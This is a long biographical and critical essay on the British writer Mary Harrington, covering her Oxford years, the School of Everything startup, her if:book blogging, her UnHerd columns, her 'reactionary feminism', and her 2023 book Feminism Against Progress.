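# Mary Harrington: her education, journalism, books and writing on technology

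## Education and working life before journalism, to 2019

Mary Harrington is a British writer and a contributing editor at the online magazine UnHerd. She is probably best known for "reactionary feminism", her term for a feminism that defends women's interests by opposing, rather than extending, the pursuit of freedom and progress, and for her 2023 book arguing for it, *Feminism Against Progress*. In recent years she has also written a good deal about screens, reading and artificial intelligence. She became a journalist at about forty, after a series of jobs with little in common, and much of what she later wrote about had already come up in her work by then.

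### School and Oxford

Harrington was born in the United Kingdom in 1979. She lived in several European countries as a child, according to her publisher's author page, Simon & Schuster's *Mary Harrington*. McBain (2023), in *Mary Harrington*, an interview for the New Statesman, describes a "normie" childhood in the Home Counties, the commuter belt around London, with a father in IT and a mother who taught. Neither account gives dates, but both could be accurate if the family moved around and then returned home. Harrington says she was the odd one out among her contemporaries, reading Nietzsche in the bath and subscribing to *Green Anarchist*.

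Harrington went to a Steiner Waldorf school, one of a loose international group based on the ideas of the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner. Waldorf teachers start formal reading late, at about seven, and give much of the day to stories, painting, music and handwork. Many of the schools also ask parents to keep young children away from television, on the view that ready-made pictures displace the ones children imagine for themselves. Harrington drew on this caution decades later in an argument about screens. On the Palladium podcast *Towards a Healthy Postmodernism with Mary Harrington* (2020), she remembered studying Ancient Egypt at school, then Greece, then Rome, in an order that implied a story. Nobody told the pupils where the story was heading, but she assumed it was heading somewhere. Philosophers call that belief teleology, the idea that history or life has a built-in direction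 and purpose.

Harrington began studying English literature at Oxford in 1998 and graduated in 2002 with a first, the highest class of degree. In her first year she encountered critical theory, a tradition in the humanities that interprets texts, identities and institutions as products of power.

Harrington later wrote an example of the method in *books and the man i sing*, a 2007 blog post published under the name sebastian mary. Its subject was Alexander Pope, the eighteenth-century poet who mocked the hack writers of his day in *The Dunciad*. A traditional reader sees Pope as a man of taste defending good writing against bad, while a critical theorist asks what he stood to gain. Cheap printing had flooded the market with rivals, and Pope was among the first English writers to live by selling his own copyrighted work. By teaching readers to sort writing into high and low, he ranked himself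 above his rivals. On this reading, "high culture" is part of how certain writers made a living rather than a plain description of the best books.

This is ordinary literary history when applied to one poet, but as a student Harrington applied it to everything. She explains the damaging reasoning in *How to Find Meaning When Everything is Power* (2020), an essay for the American magazine Palladium. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure separated a word from what it means. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida then pointed out that defining a word requires more words, which also need defining, so the chain never reaches anything outside language. Harrington drew the political conclusion that if no meaning rests on solid ground, the meanings that prevail must do so because somebody had the power to impose them.

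She took this very hard. Oxford's buildings had seemed to her a store of traditions where she might find a place, but overnight they came to seem hostile. She told a friend that the city's spires were "barbed penises straining to penetrate the sky". In the podcast she recalled that even a canal could feel like an intrusion into her mind.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Derrida, as Harrington acknowledges. She told Palladium that she was "kind of loopy at that point anyway", for unrelated reasons, and that the theorists are subtler than the version of them she took away as an undergraduate. In her essay, she concedes that most of her fellow students learned the same ideas and carried on as normal. The podcast's host, Wolf Tivy, also pointed out a weakness in the argument: a person can teach the word "red" by pointing at something red, so words do not depend only on other words for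 their meaning. By 2020 Harrington agreed with him that concepts can be partly social products and still have some connection to the world, which she could not see at nineteen or twenty.

### The startup and the blog

The fullest list of what she did next is on The Symbolic World's author page, *Mary Harrington*, which says she "tried her best to avoid" a writing career. According to the page, she worked as a janitor and a secretary, founded a startup, curated art, promoted clubs, wrote commercial copy, managed marketing for a company and practised as a psychotherapist before becoming a stay-at-home mother. Only the two jobs that involved the internet are dated and documented elsewhere. A biography from Rebel Wisdom, a British media company that hosted her at its events, identifies them as co-founding School of Everything, a marketplace for learning, and working as a researcher for the Institute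 for the Future of the Book, a think tank based in New York.

*What will you teach?*, the founders' own history of School of Everything, lists Harrington as one of five first-time entrepreneurs who set up the company in September 2006, alongside Peter Brownell, Andy Gibson, Dougald Hine and Paul Miller. They wanted to build an "eBay for learning", where people who could teach the guitar or Spanish would advertise to learners nearby and meet them in person, for money or for love of the subject. The founders believed that mass schooling was a relic of the industrial revolution and that people learn best when they choose what, when and from whom. They insisted that they were not trying to put more people in front of screens. Investors put in £350,000 in late 2007 and another £275,000 in early 2009. Harrington told McBain that the founders had all expected to get "filthy, stinking rich" while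 paying their taxes and saving the world. The site matched thousands of learners with teachers but never became the business they had hoped for.

At the same time, the Institute for the Future of the Book's blog, if:book, carried dozens of posts by "sebastian mary", and several pieces of evidence link that name to Harrington. She writes in her Palladium essay that in her twenties she changed her name to Sebastian, to see what it felt like, and then settled for a while on Sebastian Mary. Her Rebel Wisdom biography places her at the Institute. In the Institute post *the alternate universe algorithm*, a colleague refers to "Mary's recent posts" on new forms of fiction on the web, Sebastian Mary's main subject. In mid-2008 the blogger gave her age as 29, which is consistent with a birth date of 1979.

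She got the position more or less by accident. That summer, writing as sebastian mary, she was working through four years of the blog's archive, and *google, digitization and archives* traced, among other things, its coverage of Google's library scanning. In a companion piece, "if:janus", she explained how she had joined. She had left a comment, someone called Bob had emailed her in reply, and about a week later they met for tea at the Royal Court, a London theatre. She assumed if:book was a volunteer effort, like everything else she did online, and asked for posting rights. Soon after her first post, the Institute invited her to New York.

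Her early posts are enthusiastic. In an essay in the January 2007 archive of the Institute for the Future of the Book (2007), she argued that the web had already produced its own kind of literature, the alternate reality game. The makers of these games scatter a story across websites, emails, phone calls and live events, and players collaborate online to piece it together. She liked the way the games used the rest of the internet as raw material, as a DJ uses other people's records. The "vultures" in her title were marketing departments, which had noticed the form as quickly as she had, and one celebrated game was a trailer for *Halo 2*.

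In a longer post, which the Institute for the Future of the Book (2007) files under April, Harrington set out a theory of storytelling on the web. She argued that a printed book has clear limits, a fixed text and a named author, and that opening it signals to the reader that the make-believe has begun. The web has none of these features. Its readers skip between fragments, add to what they find, and can seldom be sure whether a page is in earnest. A story made for the web would therefore be fragmentary, its makers would share authorship with the audience, and people would play it instead of suspending disbelief. The novel was only one way of telling stories, and a fairly recent one. She added, taking the point from a colleague, that the web was in many respects closer to oral storytelling than to modern fiction.

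The results of such projects disappointed Harrington. *A Million Penguins*, a publisher's experiment in letting anybody edit a novel, had produced gibberish. A game about an oil shortage that had excited her turned out worthy and dull. After taking part in a round-robin story for the website openDemocracy, she concluded that it badly needed "a patient and despotic editor". She wrote that she was still squarely on the side of open and shared creation. But she was already writing that groups with no one in charge make poor work, a year or more before she learned the same lesson from the startup.

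She also had mixed feelings about the literary canon. In a 2007 post she took the critical theorist's view that it was the product of the privilege of "mostly-heterosexual dead white European males", but she also mourned the reverence she had felt for it as a teenager and the shared references it gave people. By mid-2008 she was uneasy about the web too. A post that began by cheerfully describing a tool for adding comments to video ended with her wondering whether writers were about to become obsolete and admitting that "a fully post-literate world" unnerved her.

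Her unease soon passed. In early 2009 sebastian mary argued that authors pad an essay's worth of ideas to 80,000 words because print publishers have fixed costs to cover. The iPod had broken albums into single songs, and she expected a good reading device to do the same for prose by storing and sorting short essays. She answered the worry that the web was ruining people's capacity for deep thought by saying that writers freed from the constraints of print were trying out new ways to communicate. She predicted that long books would stay on paper and that only "a handful of eccentrics" would read *War and Peace* on a small screen. The forecast was poor, as the Kindle soon showed. She kept its premise, that sustained reading depends on the physical book, but by the 2020s she was no longer relaxed about what would follow if the book lost its place.

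### How she changed her mind

The Palladium essay describes how the beliefs she held in her twenties broke down. After Oxford she had put together a working philosophy of what she called "temporary certainties", which held that no meaning is finally stable but many are stable enough to act on. She reasoned that if every assertion was an act of power, she was as entitled as anyone to make assertions. She also tried to live in ways that would keep anyone from dominating anyone else, through communes, relationships without fixed commitments, a gender presentation that was neither male nor female, and a company without a management hierarchy.

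It worked "for a while". She found that people need to know who answers to whom to get anything done, and that a group that refuses to have leaders acquires them anyway, often worse ones because nobody will admit they exist. She grew bitter about this and, by her own account, so obnoxious to work with that her colleagues expelled her from the startup, which was "failing anyway". She does not name the company in the essay, but School of Everything is the only one her biographies mention. Its founders remember the period more kindly, and investors were still backing it in early 2009. Along with the job, she lost her best friend and her social circle. The financial crash of 2008 came at about the same time and discredited, in her eyes, the other story of inevitable progress, in which liberal democracy and global markets would spread everywhere.

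She then met the man she later married, and gave up the idea that a stable attachment would mean losing her integrity. She also trained part-time as a psychotherapist for about five years, starting in her late twenties. The essay's central argument came from that training.

Classical psychoanalysis saw the analyst as a detached observer of the patient. Later analysts hold instead that therapist and client create the encounter together, each bringing an unconscious that neither fully controls. Psychoanalysis had lost its neutral standpoint, as literary theory had, yet therapists went on working and their clients sometimes got better. Harrington concluded that she had made a mistake in her reasoning at Oxford. It may be true that nobody stands outside the web of meanings, but it does not follow that meanings are worthless or that two people can never truly meet.

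That reasoning is logically sound, since the lack of a perfect foundation does not make everything built without one a fraud. Her positive claim, that such meetings are truthful, rests on her experience as a client and therapist. A sceptic could argue that power is at work in the consulting room too, and Harrington admits that she could take her own claim apart in the same way, but she prefers to trust what she experienced.

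The essay then turns from her own case to the universities, where its argument is weaker. Harrington argues that student politics had fallen into the same predicament she had escaped. She reasons that any definition leaves something out, so a movement that demands total inclusion is in effect demanding an end to shared meaning, which she calls "semiocide". Students learn that they must invent an authentic self and that they need other people to recognise it, but also that other people's categories are a form of violence. She writes that it is no wonder so many are miserable. She asks for compassion, while others on her side of the argument mocked the students, and she allows that the effort to uncover hidden bias has some merit.

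She gives no figures for the misery and does not consider other causes. She also accuses the same movement of setting up a rigid new hierarchy, with the most marginalised at the top, which is hard to reconcile with her charge that it wants to abolish meaning altogether. She was more careful on the podcast, where she said that she could not see into other people's minds and that campus politics looked to her like "a mass version" of her own crisis.

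Harrington's 2023 book describes the end of these beliefs as a loss of faith, but in the 2020 essay she still accepted that meanings are unstable and that power helps to hold them in place. She no longer concluded that one should therefore tear them down. Writing in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, she asked readers to rebuild institutions and, "yes—hierarchies".

### Marketing, motherhood and a blog

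After the crash, she paid for the therapy training by working in marketing, according to Rebel Wisdom. Klemperer and Jones, who reviewed her 2023 book for the British left-wing journal *Renewal*, report that her LinkedIn page suggests she later worked as a diversity consultant in the shipping industry until 2021. They are the only source for this job, which none of her own biographies mention. If they are right, she kept advising companies on diversity for about two years after she began publishing criticism of progressive politics.

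By then she had married, moved to a small town and had a daughter. While at home with the child, she started a political blog, which The Symbolic World describes as having a very small audience of other mothers. They told her to pitch her articles more widely. She did, and UnHerd ran her first column in 2019.

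## The UnHerd columns and the essay "Reactionary Feminism", 2019 to 2022

UnHerd was two years old when Harrington began writing for it. Paul Marshall, a British hedge fund manager, founded the site in London in July 2017 and still owns it. Its first editor was Tim Montgomerie, a Conservative activist who had earlier founded ConservativeHome, a website that covers the party (ConservativeHome, 2023). Montgomerie left in 2018. Freddie Sayers joined in 2019 and is now editor-in-chief and chief executive. The name is a pun on "herd" and "unheard", and UnHerd still promises on its homepage to challenge the herd with bold new thinking.

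Marshall endowed the site, which was free to read at first. The Morning Star, a socialist newspaper, later put his spending on it at around £1.6 million a year. He also co-owns GB News, a right-wing television channel, and in 2024 he bought The Spectator, the weekly magazine closest to the Conservative Party, for £100 million. The news agency AFP, in *Paul Marshall*, describes UnHerd as respected and "centre-right-leaning". In The New World, a British weekly, James Ball grants that UnHerd still runs mainstream columnists and some pieces from the left, but says it relies on endlessly repeating the same arguments about culture wars and cancel culture.

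The earliest entry in UnHerd's list of Harrington's columns is from 11 September 2019. She wrote about ten more that year and, from January 2020, published nearly every week, on subjects including tradwives, veganism, hate crime and the ugliness of children's books. She still signed herself a columnist in mid-2021 and had become a contributing editor by October 2022. A more recent version of UnHerd's page of writers lists her first, with three long columns in a fortnight.

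### "Why conservatism is failing"

Harrington's first subject was economics, though she also wrote plenty about the culture war. In the September 2019 column, she argued that every political philosophy has a sacred idea to which its followers will sacrifice everything else, and that for modern conservatives this idea is growth, as measured by gross domestic product (GDP). She thought Margaret Thatcher's governments had made conservatism and the free market look like the same thing, so that a conservative could no longer support anything that might slow the economy.

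She then described what conservatives had given up as a result. Her best example is care. A parent who stays at home with a baby adds nothing to GDP, but one who takes a job and pays a nursery adds to it twice. A party devoted to growth will therefore push parents into work even if they would rather be at home. She saw the same priority in a proposal by the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank founded by the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith, to keep older people in work, and asked who would look after the grandchildren.

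Harrington also argued that Conservatives once valued home ownership because it helped people put down roots, but had come to treat houses as investments. Landlords now owned over 40% of the council homes sold cheaply to tenants under Thatcher's Right to Buy scheme. She made similar complaints about farming and immigration, and accused Conservative home secretaries of letting in large numbers of people while insulting them. She concluded that Conservatives must either make growth a lower priority or find another name for themselves.

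Harrington's point about care is sound, since GDP leaves out unpaid work. She concedes that growth has on the whole done good, and says only that its benefits now reach a shrinking share of people, but gives no figures to show this. The column says less about the alternative, and does not explain who would pay for parents to stay at home, or for the care of the old, in an economy that had stopped growing.

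Three months later the Conservatives won a large majority, which seemed to undercut Harrington's column about their failure. But the Canadian social conservative Jonathon Van Maren quoted her at length in *Has conservatism failed?* and took Boris Johnson's victory as a sign that the right could win new voters once it loosened its attachment to free markets. He also saw that her complaint about the Tories fitted a quarrel then dividing American conservatives, over whether government should protect individual liberty or pursue a common good.

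The second side of that quarrel is usually called post-liberalism, a family of political views holding that liberalism's stress on individual autonomy has damaged communities, families and the common good. In Britain, as Klemperer and Jones point out, the word was first used by intellectuals close to the Labour Party, who wanted social democrats to care more about community. In the United States it has always been a Catholic conservative term. By July 2020 Harrington was explaining what had drawn her to post-liberalism, on a podcast from the Christian think tank Theos, *Elizabeth Oldfield speaks to writer and Unherd columnist Mary Harrington*. Her habit of starting from economic conditions somewhat resembles the older, British version. She joked to McBain that some readers on the right would throw her book out of the window if they realised how Marxist her approach was.

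### "Reactionary Feminism"

The term "reactionary feminism" comes from Harrington's essay *Reactionary Feminism*, which the American religious magazine First Things published in June 2021. The essay opens with Harrington, at about ten, noticing that her father got up after meals and left her mother to clear the dishes, and that her brothers were learning to do the same. She could help her mother out of solidarity, or claim the same status as the boys and leave her mother with the work. Feminism attracted her because it imagined women as "creatures in our own right, rather than second-class support humans".

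Harrington found that feminism came with other commitments in the name of progress, and she tried to live by all of them. The essay describes the startup more briefly and bluntly than she did in Palladium, and it adds a second failure, that of an all-lesbian community where she had been living, which was supposed to be equal and sexually free. The members competed over who slept with whom and who cleaned the kitchen, and excluding men did not stop them from exploiting each other. Her grandmother, who had been a farmer, a doctor and a single mother, advised her to grow her hair and get married. Harrington laughed, but she met her husband soon afterwards, and she says she has found more equality in making a home with him than she did in the commune.

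Harrington therefore sees patriarchy as the accumulated result of many attempts to balance the partly conflicting interests of the two sexes, whereas radical feminists, as she describes them, see it as something like a conspiracy of men against women. She argues that sex before marriage carries greater risks for women, so a rule that sex should wait for marriage protects them at least as much as it controls them. Men are also stronger and more violent on average, she argues, so women may lose by mocking the codes of chivalry that restrain men. She accepts that such customs have led to injustices, but thinks that the sexes are not interchangeable and that no arrangement will ever make their positions perfectly symmetrical.

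Harrington then asks who gains from freedom and progress today. Someone still has to mop the floor and watch the baby when both parents work. Men were supposed to do half of this, and some do, but well-off couples mostly hire other women, many of them immigrants. Harrington calls the result a Ponzi scheme, because each woman's liberation depends on another woman further down. A lawyer may find a career liberating, but a waitress working extra shifts to pay the rent may well prefer to be at home. Harrington cites the sociologist Catherine Hakim, who found that about 20% of women want a life centred on work, another 20% one centred on home, and the remaining 60% a mixture.

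Hakim's figures also count against Harrington. They show that only a minority of women want full-time careers, as Harrington says, but also that about four in five want some paid work. Many of those women can thank feminists that employers will hire mothers at all.

Her deeper argument is about pregnancy. McBain reports that a traumatic birth almost killed Harrington, and that afterwards she began to feel that she and her daughter were not separate people. In the essay she generalises from this experience, arguing that liberals see a person as a free-standing individual who owns their own body, and that this does not describe a pregnant woman, because another life depends on hers. Harrington thinks the public is confused about this, since the same person may defend late abortion as bodily freedom and disapprove of a pregnant woman drinking a glass of wine.

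This is less of a contradiction than she suggests. One can consistently believe that a woman may decide whether to carry a pregnancy and that, if she decides to, she owes some care to the child who will be born. But the example does show that hardly anyone treats bodily autonomy as absolute, which may be enough for her argument.

Harrington thinks feminists on the left and right make the same mistake. She argues that those on the left want to remove every constraint that comes with being female, to the point of defending commercial surrogacy and abolishing sex as a legal category, while those on the right praise motherhood but oppose the money that would make it easier. Her example is Angela Rachidi of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rachidi objected to a child allowance proposed by the Republican senator Mitt Romney on the grounds that over a third of unmarried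 women would work at least an hour less each week. Harrington considers an extra hour with their children a good reason to pay the allowance.

She concludes that a feminism which supports mothers has to oppose progress. She does not want to give up the vote or become her husband's ward. She also rejects the tradwife movement, whose members hope to revive the sex roles of the 1950s, because those roles depended on an industrial economy that is disappearing. She asks instead for "more and better obligations" on both sexes. She starts from the premises that male and female bodies differ, that nobody can change sex, that most women want children, and that children do better with two parents in a stable home. She mentions artificial intelligence once, listing it with biotechnology and a new oligarchy as part of the bleak age she expects.

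The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of progress. Harrington opposes progress "insofar as it entails freedom from obligation and constraint", and if progress means that, mothers do have reason to be wary of it. But most people who call themselves progressive would also count child allowances and longer maternity leave as progress, and Harrington favours both.

A longer essay for the policy journal American Affairs, *Liberated Enough*, gave the history behind her argument. On an early American farm, the husband grew grain and wool, and the wife turned them into bread and cloth while minding the children, so both worked in the same place. Between 1800 and 1860, the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 83% to 53%. Work moved to factories and offices, and middle-class wives were left to run the home without an income. Harrington regards the early campaigns for women's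 property and votes as a justified response to that change, and thinks the conditions that justified them are now passing. She acknowledges that this is mainly the story of middle-class white women in English-speaking countries. She also goes further on policy than in First Things, asking the state to shield women, children and family life from the market. The history became the basis of her 2023 book.

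### A robot in the House of Lords

In October 2022 Ai-Da, a humanoid robot built to make art, "gave evidence" to a House of Lords inquiry into technology and the creative industries. Some of the peers were reportedly terrified. Harrington responded nine days later with *How robots make us human*, a typical column. She begins in 1770 at the court of the Habsburg empress Maria Theresa, where an inventor presented a life-size mechanical figure that could beat people at chess. The figure became known as the Mechanical Turk, toured Europe and America, and played against Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. It was a hoax, with a human player hidden inside.

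Harrington thinks the hidden man is the important part. She argues that people stare at the lifelike machine and miss what machinery is doing to workers out of sight. She connects lifelike machines to industrial ones through Jacques de Vaucanson, the French inventor who delighted the court in 1740 with a mechanical duck that quacked, flapped and appeared to defecate. In 1745 he also built an automated loom, and machines descended from it ruined the English hand-weavers. Karl Marx called the weavers' slow extinction the most horrible tragedy in history.

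Harrington then returns to the present with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small data tasks where some workers earned as little as 97 cents an hour. She also describes warehouse staff driven to exhaustion by algorithms, moderators traumatised by what they have to watch, and people hired to pretend to be chatbots. Another example is Quinn, a robot receptionist that lets a hotel chain replace its front desks with a few remote operators. She expects conversation with a person to become a luxury once machines handle ordinary service, as handwoven cloth did.

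Vaucanson is a strong link because he built both the duck and the loom, but other links are looser. Harrington notes that "robot" was once the word for the forced labour that Habsburg peasants owed their landlords, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that Hungarian estates bought steam ploughs after the state abolished this labour. But those peasants had gained their freedom, so the episode fits poorly in a story about what machines take from the poor. She also claims that the medieval West largely lost interest in technology, although medieval craftsmen built the first mechanical clocks, and she herself says that Descartes compared the universe to a clock.

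ChatGPT came out less than six weeks later and made part of her argument outdated. Harrington had written that the machines companies roll out at scale "don't bother aiming for verisimilitude", but chatbots that talked very much like people soon became the most widely used AI products. Her other main point, that automation tends to rearrange people's work to suit the machine, did not depend on how lifelike the machines were, and she returned to it in her later columns on AI.

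Klemperer and Jones find her conclusions "frequently sinister" but credit her with connections nobody else would make, such as those between Elizabethan astrologers and predictive algorithms, or between the online misogynist Andrew Tate and John Stuart Mill.

### The newsletter and her political allies

Harrington also writes a Substack newsletter, for years titled *Reactionary Feminist*. Reletter, a newsletter directory, dates its start to about 2020 and lists 217 issues and "thousands of paid subscribers". The directory describes it as twice weekly, while the philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn calls it weekly. The issue count averages about one every ten days over the whole period. She uses the newsletter for essays on feminism, technology and the internet, for travel notes and, more recently, for previews of her second book. Her journalism has also appeared in the Times, the Spectator,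 the New Statesman, the Daily Mail and the New York Post, and she has reviewed histories of American feminism for The Lamp, a Catholic magazine.

By 2023 she had formal ties to several conservative groups, which Klemperer and Jones list. She sat on the board of the New Social Covenant Unit, a small think tank run by the Conservative MPs Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates. She was involved in Fairer Disputations, an American-backed group of writers who want feminism to start from sex differences. In May 2023 she spoke in London at the National Conservatism conference, part of an international series that brings together nationalists, religious conservatives and critics of the free market. According to Prospect, the senior Conservatives David Frost and Jacob Rees-Mogg had promoted it as a way to bring "new life to our conservative traditions".

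Kruger's case for the conference is close to Harrington's first column. In *How the Conservatives can win again*, he argued that the free market relies on social habits and institutions that it also wears away, a point he credited to Marx and the philosopher John Gray. Gray, writing in the New Statesman, agreed that Kruger and Cates had seen a real conflict between markets and social cohesion, but warned that post-liberal conservatism had contradictions of its own.

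Not all of her allies share her reasoning. Harrington argues mostly from the human body and economic history. One contributor to Fairer Disputations replies that nature alone cannot explain why the sexes are equal, and that Catholic teaching about human dignity would give reactionary feminism a firmer basis.

Klemperer and Jones believe all this shows that she has real influence. They describe her as a guide to the mood of the international right, and cite praise from the Conservative minister Michael Gove and from Sebastian Morello, who called her a "quasi-prophetess". They also take her book, and British post-liberals' praise for it, as a sign that the more radical American version of post-liberalism has almost completely absorbed the British one. Their evidence shows that prominent conservatives read her and invite her to events, but it doesn't include a law or party policy that changed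 because of her.

Her admirers mostly praise her as a critic. The Upheaval, a Substack newsletter, praises her for puncturing the orthodoxies of left and right, and the philosopher Kathleen Stock calls her one of progressive feminism's "most ingenious critics". *Polluted Erotic Ecologies*, a review of her book in First Things, ranks her among the most important living writers on gender, though the magazine was hardly neutral, having published her best-known essay. Andrew Brown, who interviewed her for the Church Times, wrote that nobody he had interviewed had caused more argument among his friends. In *Mary Harrington interview*, Brown (2023) observed that readers go along with her arguments and then recoil from her conclusion, but he wondered where else her premises could lead.

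## Feminism Against Progress, 2023

Harrington's first book began with a contradiction left over from the 2021 essay. She no longer believed in progress but still believed in feminism, which people often cite as the best evidence that progress is real. In a later interview, National Catholic Register's *Mary Harrington on Feminism, Motherhood, and the Myths of Progress*, she said she had tried to resolve it by rereading the history of the women's movement as a history of technological change.

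Forum, an imprint of Swift Press, published *Feminism Against Progress* in Britain on 2 March 2023, and the paperback came out on 1 February 2024. Regnery, a conservative publisher, brought out the American edition in the spring of 2023. Harrington calls the first part of the book "Memes + material conditions". She uses "memes" to mean a culture's ideas and habits about how to live, and "material conditions" to mean, roughly, its tools and economy. In most of her story the tools change first and the ideas follow, although the heading gives the two equal weight.

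### From the household to the factory

The book begins with the history from her American Affairs essay, in which work left the home for the factory. Harrington's best example, which First Things picks out, is weaving. A loom is fairly safe and can stand out of a toddler's reach, and a weaver can pause to feed a baby. Once machines moved the work into factories, with twelve-hour days, she could no longer weave and look after her children at the same time. On this account, the new way of making cloth was enough, without any change in attitudes to women, to make small children a handicap and a man with nobody to look after the model worker.

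Harrington calls this process "disembedding", a term she takes from Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi argued that markets pull work and people out of the household and community ties that once governed them. Harrington argues that industry first pulled women out of the shared work of the household, and that contraception later detached them from the limits of their own bodies.

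In *Mary Harrington on the Family* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that the old household was as good as Harrington imagines and calls Polanyi's picture of medieval life "a romantic fiction". One of his readers added that a family making candles in the 1500s would have needed servants and apprentices, and would have treated them worse than its own members. These are fair points, but they weaken Harrington's hopes of reviving the household more than they weaken her history, because factory work is hard to combine with caring for a baby even if life in the cottage was miserable.

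The book treats feminism as a response to this upheaval, one in which ideas did play some part. Harrington sees two camps. The first, which she calls the feminism of care, defended women's interests as mothers and celebrated their "sphere" of home, education and moral life. By the twentieth century its supporters were asking for protection at work, maternity care and help for widows. The second, the feminism of freedom, wanted women to enter the market on the same terms as men, with nurseries and other institutions taking over some of the work of the home. She thinks that the two sides needed each other, and that they argued productively until about the mid-twentieth century.

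### Cyborg theocracy

In Harrington's view, the contraceptive pill ended the argument. Women's bodies would always put them at a disadvantage in a market that treated everyone alike, so the feminists of freedom needed a way to make those bodies matter less. The pill provided it, with legal abortion as a backup.

Harrington calls the contraceptive pill the first transhumanist technology. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome natural human limits. Most medicine tries to restore a body to health, but the pill stops a normal function of a healthy body to give the user more freedom. Harrington thinks that once the public accepted this, it had no firm reason to refuse later interventions of the same kind.

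Technology is only part of the cause at this step. According to First Things, the feminists of freedom helped to produce the pill and make it normal, so some people must have wanted the freedom before the drug existed. A weaker form of Harrington's claim still holds. Some people had long wanted this freedom while others opposed it, and a cheap, reliable product let one side win.

From then on, she argues, a woman could count as a full person only with technical help. At a 2023 event in Washington hosted by the online journal Public Discourse and the Catholic Information Center, Harrington said that to be both a woman and a person is now "to be a cyborg". She took the word from Donna Haraway, whose 1985 *Cyborg Manifesto* welcomed the blurring of human and machine. Harrington rejects Haraway's conclusions but thinks she understood modern feminism better than the people who write about "having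 it all".

This is the background to "cyborg theocracy", the book's best-known phrase. In an interview with Morello, in *The Reactionary Feminist Fight against Cyborg Theocracy*, Harrington defined it as the moral and political order that grows out of the belief that people are freest when technology underwrites their freedom. She calls it a "theocracy" because she thinks its supporters defend it as a faith. She told Morello that feminists once spoke of abortion as a necessary evil, but that it now has "a sacramental quality".

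She explained the economics to Morello by comparing the body to common land. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Parliament's Inclosure Acts turned fields that villagers had shared into private property, which the owners could buy, sell and exploit. Harrington thinks something similar has happened to human bodies since the 1960s. In her account, a technology frees some part of life from its natural limits, and people gain freedom and wealth. But the old desires and differences remain, and a market develops in which people charge for them. Her examples include dating apps, pornography, commercial surrogacy and the trade in human eggs.

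When Andrew Brown objected that the rich have always used the bodies of the poor, for example as wet nurses, Harrington told him that she meant something more literal. She cited a bill then before the Massachusetts legislature that offered prisoners shorter sentences for donating organs or bone marrow. The bill shows that some legislators would trade in body parts, but it doesn't show that the pill led them to it.

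Harrington uses the term "Meat Lego Gnosticism" for the belief that the self is separate from the body and may rearrange the body like a set of parts. The Gnostics were early religious groups who believed the spirit was trapped in matter. Harrington sees the belief most clearly in the idea that a person can change sex, and describes transgender people as "canaries in the coalmine" for a much wider estrangement from the body.

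She also has a theory about why professional women so often support this idea. In the New Statesman's *feminist case against progress* (2023), Janice Turner, who writes for the Times, calls the theory interesting but debatable. Women who work with their minds compete directly with men, and they fear that if they admit sex matters "below the neck", others will decide it matters above the neck too. Harrington calls these women the "priestesses" of the new order. The women it harms are poorer, and more likely to share a prison with a male-bodied inmate or to rent out a womb.

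Harrington's weakest causal claim is about nurseries. In the chapter "The Devouring Mother", she notes that young adults began demanding emotional "safety" from institutions about two decades after nursery care spread, and suggests that nursery care may have led to these demands. She admits that this is "difficult to prove", and much else changed in those decades. In *Hunting for Harmony*, a very favourable review for the Claremont Review of Books, the American conservative Helen Roy (2023) asks whether conservatives can fairly complain about the daycare generation while ignoring the economic pressures that send its mothers out to work.

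### Marriage, men and abortion

Harrington told her Washington audience that she had found criticism much easier than suggesting what to do, since somebody was bound to hate any policy she named. She eventually gave up trying to please everyone and wrote down three arguments she wished she had heard at university.

The first is for marriage. She wants couples to treat it as a covenant and to stay in marriages that are imperfect but good enough, because raising children alone is hard for anyone who isn't rich. She also wants them to expect less of each other. In a chapter on abolishing what she calls "Big Romance", she argues that searching for a soulmate leads women to turn down men who would make decent partners.

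In the marriage Harrington has in mind, both partners would work from home at least some of the time and might have several sources of income. She writes that such a marriage owes "more to the 1450s than the 1950s", because it restores some of the interdependence of the old household. Schliesser points out that the arrangement doesn't require a man and a woman, although Harrington defends marriage in those terms.

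Her second argument is that men should have places of their own. She thinks that opening every club and workplace to women helped a minority of professionals but harmed a much larger number of ordinary men, who had no power to guard and who lost the company of older men. Boys learn to be good men from other men, she says, and those who can't find any may turn to Andrew Tate instead. She told Morello that when she goes running she passes groups of men with metal detectors, who stand hundreds of metres apart and say almost nothing, and that she is sure they are socialising. She would also let employers and institutions discriminate by sex where physical differences matter, as in prisons, sport and some physically demanding jobs.

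The third, which she calls "rewilding sex", is that women should stop taking the pill. They would track their fertility instead and sleep only with a man they love and trust. She does not want to ban contraception.

Harrington regards abortion as the "metaphysical keystone" of the whole order, because it puts a woman's freedom above the life of someone who depends on her. But she doesn't call for a general ban, and prefers limits such as twelve weeks, half the usual British limit of 24. She argues that so much of modern life assumes abortion is available that abolishing it abruptly would make women more miserable. She gave Morello the example of Romania, where Nicolae Ceaușescu's ban produced "something quite nightmarish", and told McBain that she disliked the "misogynistic excesses" of the American anti-abortion movement.

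Critics on both sides object to her position. Klemperer and Jones accuse her of supplying arguments to people who want a ban while claiming not to support them, and think she should admit it. First Things, which would go further than she does, finds her inconsistent because the social changes she wants would probably require the technology to disappear. Her caution is at least consistent with her theory that habits follow from material conditions, which implies that a government should expect trouble if it bans the technology without changing those conditions.

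### The argument about the pill

Harrington's case against the pill is typical of her reasoning. Before reliable contraception, she says, the real chance of pregnancy gave women a reason to refuse sex that nobody could dispute. Courtship developed around that risk, and when Harrington's mother was young, it still assumed that women controlled access to sex and men controlled the money.

Harrington argues that the pill replaced the risk of pregnancy with an "assumption of infertility". Once people assumed that sex would have no consequences, a woman who didn't want it had lost her best excuse. Courtship declined, casual sex became normal, and because the pill sometimes fails, women came to depend on abortion. Men no longer had to show that they could support a family before anyone would sleep with them, so they had less reason to grow up. Men and women still wanted different things, and businesses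 made money from the mismatch. Harrington thinks men also came to feel contempt for partners who asked so little of them, and that pornography turned some of that contempt into violence.

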